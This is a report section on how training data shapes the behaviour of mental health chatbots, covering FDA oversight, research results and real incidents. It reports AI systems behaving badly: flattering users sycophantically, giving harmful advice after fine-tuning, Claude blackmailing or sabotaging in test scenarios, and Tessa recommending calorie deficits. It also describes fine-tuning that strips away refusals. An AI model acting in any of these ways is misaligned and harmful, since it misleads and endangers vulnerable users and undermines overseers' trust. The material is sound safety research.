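In the United States, the FDA's authority also depends on what a product is for. Software intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition is a medical device, while software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not. The agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day". Most mental health apps reach the public as wellness products without FDA review, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). By November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health.

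In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, agreed that the agency needs detailed information about the datasets used to develop and test a generative AI device, such as their size, the types of data and the diversity of the people in them. It suggested a standard datasheet or a model card, which is a similar document about a model. It also wanted developers who use other companies' models to provide whatever information was available about how those models were trained, and to monitor the product more closely after release if little was available. This advice applies to most mental health chatbots, since they are built on other companies' models.

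The November 2025 meeting focused on mental health devices. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members wanted studies to account for false negatives, which would include suicidal users the chatbot fails to recognise. They also wanted the label to give the source of the data used to study the device, and several thought it could help to name the underlying model. The data used to study a device is not necessarily the data used to train it, so a label could give that source without disclosing anything about the training conversations.

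Jacobson, from the Therabot team, told the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee that models change too quickly for the agency to test them continuously. He proposed that developers do the testing and that the agency audit how they do it (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). This would suit a small agency, but it would make the developers' own records the main evidence.

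The committee only advises the FDA, and the agency said its briefing paper for the 2025 meeting was not guidance. A separate document on managing AI devices throughout their life was still a draft then. In May 2026, Olisaeloka and colleagues wrote that the agency was still considering how to oversee generative mental health tools.

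## Why can data that looks harmless produce a harmful chatbot?

Even if clinicians spent years reading every record in a large dataset and approved them all, a chatbot trained on it could still behave badly. This is because training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other replies, rather than storing the approved ones. Thousands of small adjustments move the model towards whatever the approved replies have in common, which may include a tendency that isn't a fault in any single reply.

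A dataset might contain 5,000 counselling replies that all begin by telling the user that their feelings make sense, which is usually a good way to begin. But if none of the users says anything false or dangerous, the dataset contains no example of a kind reply that disagrees. A model trained on it could learn to validate people's feelings or to agree with whatever they say, since both tendencies make the approved replies more likely.

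Most experiments on this problem have used general chat, computer code or deliberately wrong advice, so applying their results to mental health chatbots requires extrapolation. In one exception, Huang and colleagues trained a CBT model, and their automated judge rated it less safe after they rewarded it for therapeutic skill alone.

### Training a model to sound warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) studied warmth, a quality that most developers of support chatbots want. The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies on many subjects. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing the facts or meaning. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and fine-tuned versions the same questions about general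 knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions did worse on all four tests, by an average of 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge and 8.6 on medicine. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are larger than the average for any of the tests, so they presumably refer to particular models or types of question.

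The gap was usually wider when the user also expressed a feeling or a false belief:

| What the message contains besides the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two figures come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse a user's false belief. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and tells them they're right.

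One possible explanation is that GPT-4o introduced factual errors when it rewrote the replies. The team compared only 50 rewrites with the originals. Even if it found no errors in those, the overall error rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three.

A second experiment makes this explanation unlikely. The team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most errors from the first rewrite should have remained. Yet the cold models performed about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The problem was something about the warm style that all the replies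 in the first experiment shared.

Routine tests would probably have missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

The study doesn't show how a chatbot trained on therapy conversations would behave. Its questions had definite answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, which is warmer than most clinicians would be. But they argue that real support chatbots may learn from more emotional conversations than those in the study, which could make the problem worse. They found early evidence that the warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice.

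They suggest training on replies that disagree warmly and honestly, as a skilled therapist would, but have not tested whether this works. If it does, dialogues in which therapists sometimes disagree with their clients could help prevent sycophancy. A reviewer can check for such disagreement by counting the conversations in which the therapist kindly corrects something the client says.

### Learning from what users like

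Preference data can also make a model sycophantic, even if every rating is sincere. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then widely used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

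In an invented example, a user wants to send an angry message to their boss. Reply A suggests waiting until tomorrow, and reply B tells them to go ahead. Reply A gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from the signal based on users' ratings, while reply B gets 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total reward, A wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If they make up half, B wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The ratings are the same in both cases, and a clinician who read all of them would find nothing false to remove.

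Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

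OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had noticed a problem and changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version. It later said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases on the basis of such judgements, even when the metrics are good.

OpenAI published this explanation a week after the release and called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company doesn't report an experiment that separates the effects. The ratings came from ChatGPT's general users, but a mental health app that trained on its own users' ratings would face the same risk, since a distressed person may well prefer a reply that agrees with them.

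### Losing safeguards during fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune models that already refuse harmful requests. The extra training can weaken those refusals even if the new data has nothing to do with them.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow almost any harmful instruction. Ten other examples, which contained nothing openly toxic but trained the models to put obedience first, also made them follow harmful instructions. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly weakened the safeguards too, though less severely.

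Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the effect of ordinary data. The model may partly forget its earlier safety training, or examples of helpfulness may conflict with that training, because carrying out any request looks like the most helpful response. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a 2026 paper, summarises later findings by other researchers that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small share of the model's weights. If so, a small change in the wrong place could undo much of the safety training.

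Some harmless-looking examples do more damage than others. *DataShield* (2026) ranks training examples by how much they are likely to weaken a model's safeguards. Two newer models became much easier to misuse after training on the 1,000 riskiest examples, but remained safe after training on the 1,000 least risky.

The warm models kept their safeguards, perhaps because Ibrahim and colleagues trained them on equal numbers of six types of reply, including refusals. They did this partly to avoid training the models to stop refusing. A clinical dataset may contain no refusals, because clients in counselling rarely ask for anything a counsellor must refuse. Developers can add some and compare refusal rates before and after fine-tuning.

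None of these experiments used counselling data. Refusal tests also cover only part of what a mental health chatbot needs to do. A model might refuse every request for a method of suicide and still miss the warning sign when a user mentions giving away their dog.

### Wrong advice with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that this goes beyond no longer refusing harmful requests, because the model's behaviour changes across many subjects absent from the training data.

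Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. In some of their tests, models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one type of answer at a time and asked it 44 unrelated questions.

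Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, such as advice never to see a doctor.

Wang and colleagues think the explanation lies in the general text the model first learned from, which includes the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters, some of them malicious or sarcastic. If fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write like one of these characters, the model becomes more likely to give wrong health advice and to say anything else the character might say. The team found a pattern of activity inside the model that it called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o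 misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists rival explanations, including the intent implied by the training data and properties of the training process.

Clinicians could catch this kind of data because the individual answers are wrong. When the team mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. At that rate, a clinician who recognises 70% of wrong answers needs to read only 16 random records to have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong answer.

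However, 25% isn't a safe limit, because the toxic persona pattern was already more active with only 5% wrong answers, although the model still passed the misalignment test. The particular examples matter too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared different selections of 5% of the bad examples. One selection produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another only 20%.

The rest of the dataset also matters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal amounts of bad advice and ordinary chat. Five showed almost no emergent misalignment, including both trained on bad medical advice.

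The form of the text may matter as much as its content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written web documents on themes such as villains and domination. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Developers of mental health chatbots often convert forum posts into questions and answers, so they shouldn't assume that bad advice is less risky because a person originally wrote it.

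Training a harmful model on good answers can quickly lower its misalignment score, but it may only hide the problem. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice for 35 steps, after which its score fell to 0.5%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a later study in which models repaired in this way passed general tests but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the original bad data. For a chatbot trained on bad health advice, those prompts would be its users' health questions. Removing the bad records and training again from the original model is therefore safer than adding good records on top.

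Starting with a better-behaved model may not help either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how often a model's early training text portrayed AI systems behaving well. Models trained on more of these portrayals behaved better at first, but still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

### Traits that no reviewer can see

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Clinicians could not find the problem in the data created for that study.

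Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Software removed any output that wasn't in the requested number format. They fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained another student on lists from a model that hadn't been told it loved an animal.

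For several animals, the first student was much more likely to name the teacher's favourite. The effect was even stronger with politicians. After training on number lists from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, one model named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the other student. Cloud and colleagues had also passed on misalignment and used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

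Van der Weijden and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the lists of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so even software found little difference between them. But the effect was uneven. One of the three models they tested, Ministral, hardly changed. Another became less likely to name some animals, including dogs and elephants, after training on lists from a teacher that supposedly loved them.

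The effect may also depend on how developers fine-tune the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They found that the effect was strongest when this set was intermediate in size, and disappeared when they trained all the original weights instead.

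The effect also largely disappeared when the model's written instructions differed from those used in training. In one test, the student named wolves 98% of the time when its instructions identified it as ChatGPT, as they had in training, but only 1% of the time when they identified it as Qwen.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. This gives chatbot developers only limited reassurance, because LoRA is popular and products often use the same instructions in training and after release. It is also unclear whether training all the weights always prevents the effect. Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Ibrahim and colleagues say this service trains all the weights, but Nief and colleagues say OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works.

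Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different base models mostly failed. A developer can therefore reduce the risk, though not eliminate it, by generating training dialogues with a model unrelated to the one being fine-tuned. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work in which ordinary text passed a trait between models with different designs, and the original attempts may have failed partly because they used numbers.

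Removing the teacher's text doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed a trait to a model using only an LLM judge's scores, without showing the model anything the judge had written. Developers who use a language model to score therapy conversations during training could in principle pass on the judge's traits in the same way.

None of these studies used mental health data, but in some mental health projects the model that writes the training data and the model trained on it share a base model. Xu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Mistral on its own paraphrases of the caregivers' interviews. That was probably low-risk, because the paraphrasing model had no special trait to pass on. It would be riskier for a company to use an overly agreeable chatbot to write dialogues for its next version. Even if clinicians deleted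 every sycophantic reply, a new version built on the same base model might still become sycophantic. To notice this risk, an auditor needs to know which model wrote each record and which base model that model was built on.

### Screening data by its effect on the model

Developers can also measure how training text affects a model's internal activity. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a way to do this using what they call persona vectors. They reported that the method flagged some problematic training examples that a filter based on reading the text had missed.

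As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a persona vector for sycophancy, developers first have a model write one group of sycophantic replies and one group of honest ones. They average the activations for each group and subtract, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains:

v = average activations for sycophantic replies − average activations for honest replies

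The result, v, is a direction. Activations that move along it resemble those for sycophantic replies more closely.

The next step is to score each training record. Suppose a user writes, "I've decided to stop taking my medication because I feel fine." The reply in the dataset is "You know yourself best, so trust that." The developers run this reply through the model and record the activations, a(dataset reply). Then they let the model answer the same message itself. It might write "I'm glad you feel better, but please speak to your doctor first." They record those activations too, and calculate the projection difference:

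score = v · [a(dataset reply) − a(model's own reply)]

The dot means the same as in the cosine similarity formula. For example, if each list had only two numbers, v might be (0.6, 0.8), the activations for the dataset reply might be (2, 3), and those for the model's own reply might be (1, 1). The difference between the activations is (1, 2), so the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A high positive score suggests that training on the record would make the model more sycophantic.

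Subtracting the model's own reply matters because training on a reply changes a model very little if the model already answers that way. A sycophantic reply in the dataset would score close to zero if the model's own reply were equally sycophantic, so a low score doesn't mean that a reply is good.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested this score and three related methods on datasets in which half the examples were bad, including one of bad medical advice. In every case, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model made it substantially less "evil" or sycophantic. The projection difference often worked about as well as a much slower standard method, though a new method that combined the two approaches did best.

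Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds. At that speed, a developer could score all 56,000 PsyQA answers in a little over two hours and send the highest-scoring ones to clinicians. This would be another form of risk-targeted sampling, and it might catch records that no keyword search would find. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Chen and colleagues found that training a model on incorrect solutions to maths problems made it more "evil", although the solutions had nothing to do with harming anyone.

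To use this method, developers need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide. They also have to choose the traits in advance, so a vector for sycophancy may not detect a tendency to diagnose users. The score doesn't measure clinical quality, and a reply that rightly validates someone's grief might score high for sycophancy. Deleting every high-scoring record could therefore remove good examples. Kowal and colleagues did not test counselling data or the hidden signals in number lists.

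### When good behaviour carries over

Generalisation can also help developers, because a small amount of good data can improve a model's behaviour in situations the data doesn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional workplaces where it could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. The model did one of these things in 22% of cases on average.

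The team fine-tuned copies of the model on different data:

| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

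Thousands of examples of correct behaviour had only a small effect when the replies didn't discuss the ethical reasons for it. The advice dataset worked far better for its size, although it looked quite different from the tests. In the dataset's conversations, a user described a difficult choice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why.

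Training on dilemmas like those in the tests greatly improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. The advice dataset improved results on both. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases close to a test can make the test less able to detect a problem without doing much to fix it.

Reviewing the replies was the most important step in making the advice dataset. Claude drafted each reply, then compared it with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

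Clinicians could rewrite replies to include the reasons behind the advice. For the user who wants to stop taking medication, the chatbot could explain that stopping suddenly can cause problems even when someone feels well. Adding reasons may help a model respond better to other risky decisions, but the study doesn't test this. It involved fictional workplaces instead of therapy, used Anthropic's own models, and had a language model do the rewriting. The team also says it doesn't fully understand why some of its methods work.

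If developers train a chatbot on conversations written to match a suicide-safety test, a higher score on that test is weak evidence that the chatbot has become safer in general. They can get better evidence by leaving a whole subject, such as eating disorders, out of the new training data and checking whether the chatbot's replies on that subject improve anyway. They can then add the missing conversations and train the version they intend to release.

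## Which harms appear only when people use the chatbot?

A chatbot can learn to respond well from its training data and still harm someone, because the effect of a reply depends on who reads it and what came before. A reviewer checking a training record usually sees one message and one reply. They can't see the user's medical history, earlier conversations or what the user did after reading the reply.

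### A conversation in which every reply looks acceptable

In an invented conversation, a man tells a support chatbot that he has had amazing energy all week and has started planning his own business. Few reviewers would object if the chatbot replied, "That's great! What got you started?"

He then mentions that he sleeps three hours a night and doesn't feel tired. The chatbot writes, "It sounds like you're really absorbed in this. Try to rest when you can." High energy with little need for sleep is a warning sign of mania, a state in which people often take serious risks. The chatbot's advice would be reasonable for a busy person, but here it has missed its best chance to ask about mania.

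Next, he complains that his sister thinks he is talking too fast and wants him to see a doctor. He adds that she has never believed in him. The chatbot replies, "It hurts when the people we love don't share our excitement." The reply is kind when read alone, but in this conversation it supports him against the one person who has noticed that something is wrong.

Finally, he writes, "You're the only one who gets it. I'm resigning tomorrow and putting my savings into this." The chatbot replies that it is glad he feels understood and offers to help him write a list for the morning. To a reviewer who read only this exchange, it might look like practical help with a big decision, but all four together show a man who may be manic and now trusts a chatbot more than his sister.

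In this story, even the full transcript doesn't show that he spent a month in hospital with mania two years ago, or that he does resign the next day.

Developers can train on whole conversations, and reviewers can read them from start to finish. But if clinicians wrote or approved the earlier replies, the model mostly learns to continue conversations that have gone well. After release, it has to continue from its own replies. Once it has sided with the man against his sister, siding with him again fits the conversation better than suddenly asking about mania.

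Real users also give words private meanings. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the mental health chatbot Ash who explained a personal code of symbols and colours for self-harm. Black meant thinking about it intensely, and red meant being about to do it. When the user later sent only the code, the software that checks messages for risk missed it, but the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis resources. A reviewer who saw only the later messages would not have known what they meant.

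### What tests of whole conversations have found

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues looked for this kind of gradual harm in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They used a language model to simulate 30 users, each with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan or relying on the chatbot for closeness. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine general-purpose chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

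The model playing the user had to stay in character and try to provoke an unsafe reply, without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. It stopped when it judged that it had succeeded, or after ten messages. Another language model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores rose as conversations continued, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The chatbots' replies were less concerning when the simulated user was a healthy adult with the same six aims. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that ordinary supportive habits can worsen a particular user's illness. For example, validation comforts most people but can strengthen a delusion.

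Some of the rise probably comes from the study's design, because the simulated user kept pushing for a failure and stopped when it got one. Another experiment gives better evidence that early replies matter. The team found the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7, replaced it with a safer one, and had the same chatbot continue from there. They compared this new continuation with one from the original reply.

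The chatbot's next reply was safer after the replacement, and the difference lasted for the five further turns the team measured. But the estimated effect over those turns was only 0.41 points on the 10-point scale. In the invented conversation, it would have been worth asking about mania instead of suggesting rest, but one better reply might not have changed the outcome.

The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, says the study includes more than 90,000 clinical ratings. Language models produced nearly all of them, and 27 clinicians provided 488. When two clinicians scored the same reply, their scores correlated at 0.41, and clinicians' scores correlated with the models' at 0.49. The models therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, though neither agreement was strong.

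Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and judged the replies, the team retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still below the next-best model's 3.02 in the original test. All nine models are now out of date. The University of Oxford also warns that a test designed to provoke failures can't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

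### Single messages, follow-ups and separate conversations

Many tests still use one message at a time, which lets researchers cover far more situations. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) chose 2,046 test messages from 239,000 in 12 public mental health datasets. The test messages covered six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, violent thoughts and drug withdrawal. Five models answered each message three times, and a language model graded the replies on a five-point scale that psychologists and people with lived experience helped design.

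The models usually responded well when a message stated the danger openly. They did worse with indirect or ambiguous signs, and often relied on stock phrases that didn't fit the user's situation. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often.

The models had no earlier messages to consult, so the test partly measures how they handle missing information. A careful reply to an ambiguous message may be a question. Whether it was a good question depends on what the chatbot does with the answer, which a single-message test can't show.

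A single follow-up message can make harmful replies much more common. Stamatis and colleagues gave Ash's underlying model ten published prompts about suicide and self-harm, many times each, without the product's other safeguards. A language model judged 0.4% of the replies harmful. When the researchers followed up with "This is for a presentation", the figure rose to 10%. A dataset reviewer who read only Ash's first replies, even thousands of them, could miss this weakness.

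Danger can also build up over separate conversations. Someone might describe a violent grudge on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question about a colleague's routine on Thursday. OpenAI's safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger, are meant to connect the two. OpenAI reports that in tests covering several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

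OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves more than 4,000 times, and they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because a false note could make the chatbot treat a harmless user as dangerous in every conversation until the note expires. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It found that they made no meaningful difference to how users rated everyday chats.

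### Tessa after the experts had finished

The eating disorder chatbot Tessa showed users text that its clinical experts had never seen, which damaged its reputation and may have harmed users. The experts had written an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and the ideal of thinness.

The effect of even the team's own script depended heavily on who was reading it. Chan and colleagues describe a question about when users had felt best about their bodies. One user answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones," and Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that they could recognise a moment of confidence. The reply would have suited most people, but here it praised a memory of illness. The team later replaced much of this praise with more neutral wording.

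Cass gave Tessa its generative feature in 2022. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years and worked as a consultant in the field, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public reports that its suggestions included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

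Maxwell pointed out that advice to set a calorie target might sound harmless to most people. A reviewer might approve it in a dataset for a diet app, but it can make an eating disorder worse.

Another tester, Alexis Conason, told Tessa that she hated her body and wanted help. KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful* reports that, by her account, Tessa quickly replied with advice about losing weight in a "healthy and sustainable way".

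NEDA, which had promoted Tessa, disabled the chatbot less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots. But it had received a complaint seven months earlier, in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones. Someone quickly removed the advice. Cass's chief executive said it was part of the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, said her team had not written it.

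Cass's chief executive also said that the generative feature broke NEDA's guidelines in an incident in early 2023, which NEDA reported and Cass fixed. NEDA's chief executive didn't know which incident he meant. A shared log with the date, the exact reply and the software version would have settled these questions. It might also have prompted someone to test the whole feature after the first bad answer.

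*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it already used AI to detect whether a user's comment was positive or negative. The paper cites Tessa's inappropriate praise as evidence, but a purely scripted chatbot can make the same mistake. To prevent the diet advice, NEDA needed a contract that required clinical approval and new tests before Cass added any feature like the generative one.

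### Woebot and the rules that nobody broke

Woebot Health controlled its generative chatbot much more tightly. Its trial, described earlier, compared the generative version with a scripted one in 160 American adults. Campellone and colleagues explain that software first checked each user message for signs of danger and withheld concerning ones from the language model. Another check caught off-topic messages. The model was given written rules, such as not diagnosing, and software checked its replies for harmful content, banned words and formatting errors before users saw them.

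Neither the persona tests nor the trial revealed a breach of the rules, but the team considered four replies undesirable. Three went to one participant who had written in Spanish. The chatbot replied in Spanish, as if the participant were fluent. The fourth went to a user who had written only that they felt "hungover". The chatbot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

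That reply might amuse someone after a wedding but could hurt someone who was trying to stop drinking. The model had no other information about the user, so its reply was a guess. None of the rules covered cheerful remarks about alcohol, so the reply passed the formal check. The team recorded it only because reviewers could also note undesirable replies that broke no rule.

By the rule of three, finding no breaches in 2,207 replies is compatible with a rate of up to 0.14%, or about 1,400 per million. The upper limit is probably higher, because replies to the same person tend to be similar. The trial also excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a current plan, and company staff reviewed the replies. The result is encouraging evidence for strictly limiting what a model can do, but it provides little evidence about people in serious danger.

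### The Therabot trial

Therabot talked more freely than Woebot, and its users had more serious symptoms. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

For four weeks, the app reminded the Therabot group to use it every day. They could then use it for another four weeks without reminders. According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from Dartmouth College's research centre CTBH, 95% of the group used Therabot. They averaged 260 messages and just over six hours of use each.

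The Mental Elf gives the main results:

| Symptoms | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score, Therabot group | 6.13 points | 7.93 points |
| Average fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.63 points | 4.22 points |
| Effect size for anxiety | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Effect size for weight concerns | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The depression score comes from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. An effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. All the differences in the table favoured Therabot and were statistically significant.

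A five-point fall on the PHQ-9 counts as a meaningful improvement for a patient. The Therabot group improved by more than that, but the waiting-list group improved by almost five points by week eight without the chatbot. The difference between the groups is therefore the better estimate of what Therabot added, and it was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight.

Trained staff read every reply after Therabot sent it. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. They did this 13 times, for problems such as Therabot giving medical advice, and stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention the 13 corrections but not the 15 safety interventions.

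Thirteen corrections is roughly one for every 2,000 messages that participants sent. The Therabot group had only 106 people, so if each correction involved a different person, then within weeks about one user in eight had received a reply that staff felt they had to correct. Checking single replies would make the product look much safer than counting affected users would.

The trial also left out the people most at risk. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that it excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the most concerning replies for mania and psychosis.

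### Why the trial can't show what the expert dialogues did

The trial compared the whole Therabot package with being on a waiting list. The Therabot group got a large language model trained on conversations the team had written, a crisis detector, daily reminders and staff who read the chatbot's messages. They also knew they were getting treatment, which can improve how people rate their symptoms. Around 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. Any of these could have contributed to the Therabot group's improvement, although random assignment should have spread the other treatment fairly evenly between the groups.

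To isolate the effect of the expert dialogues, researchers would need a controlled comparison like the one described earlier, but with patients using the two versions of Therabot. The trial might compare a version trained on the expert dialogues with one trained on cheaper generated dialogues, since giving patients a chatbot trained on bad advice would be unethical.

The trial would also have to be large. Suppose that, with 106 people using each version, the cheaper chatbot needed 26 corrections and the expert-trained one 13. The trial would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting that halving. Differences in users' symptoms between two reasonably good chatbots would probably be small and hard to detect too.

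The trial is good evidence that patients like these improved more with a supervised Therabot than on a waiting list. It can't show that they would have been as safe without the staff, or that the expert dialogues caused the improvement.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Trials follow a few hundred people at most, so researchers also need to examine conversations from everyday use. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, had trained its model on anonymised psychotherapy data and expert annotations.

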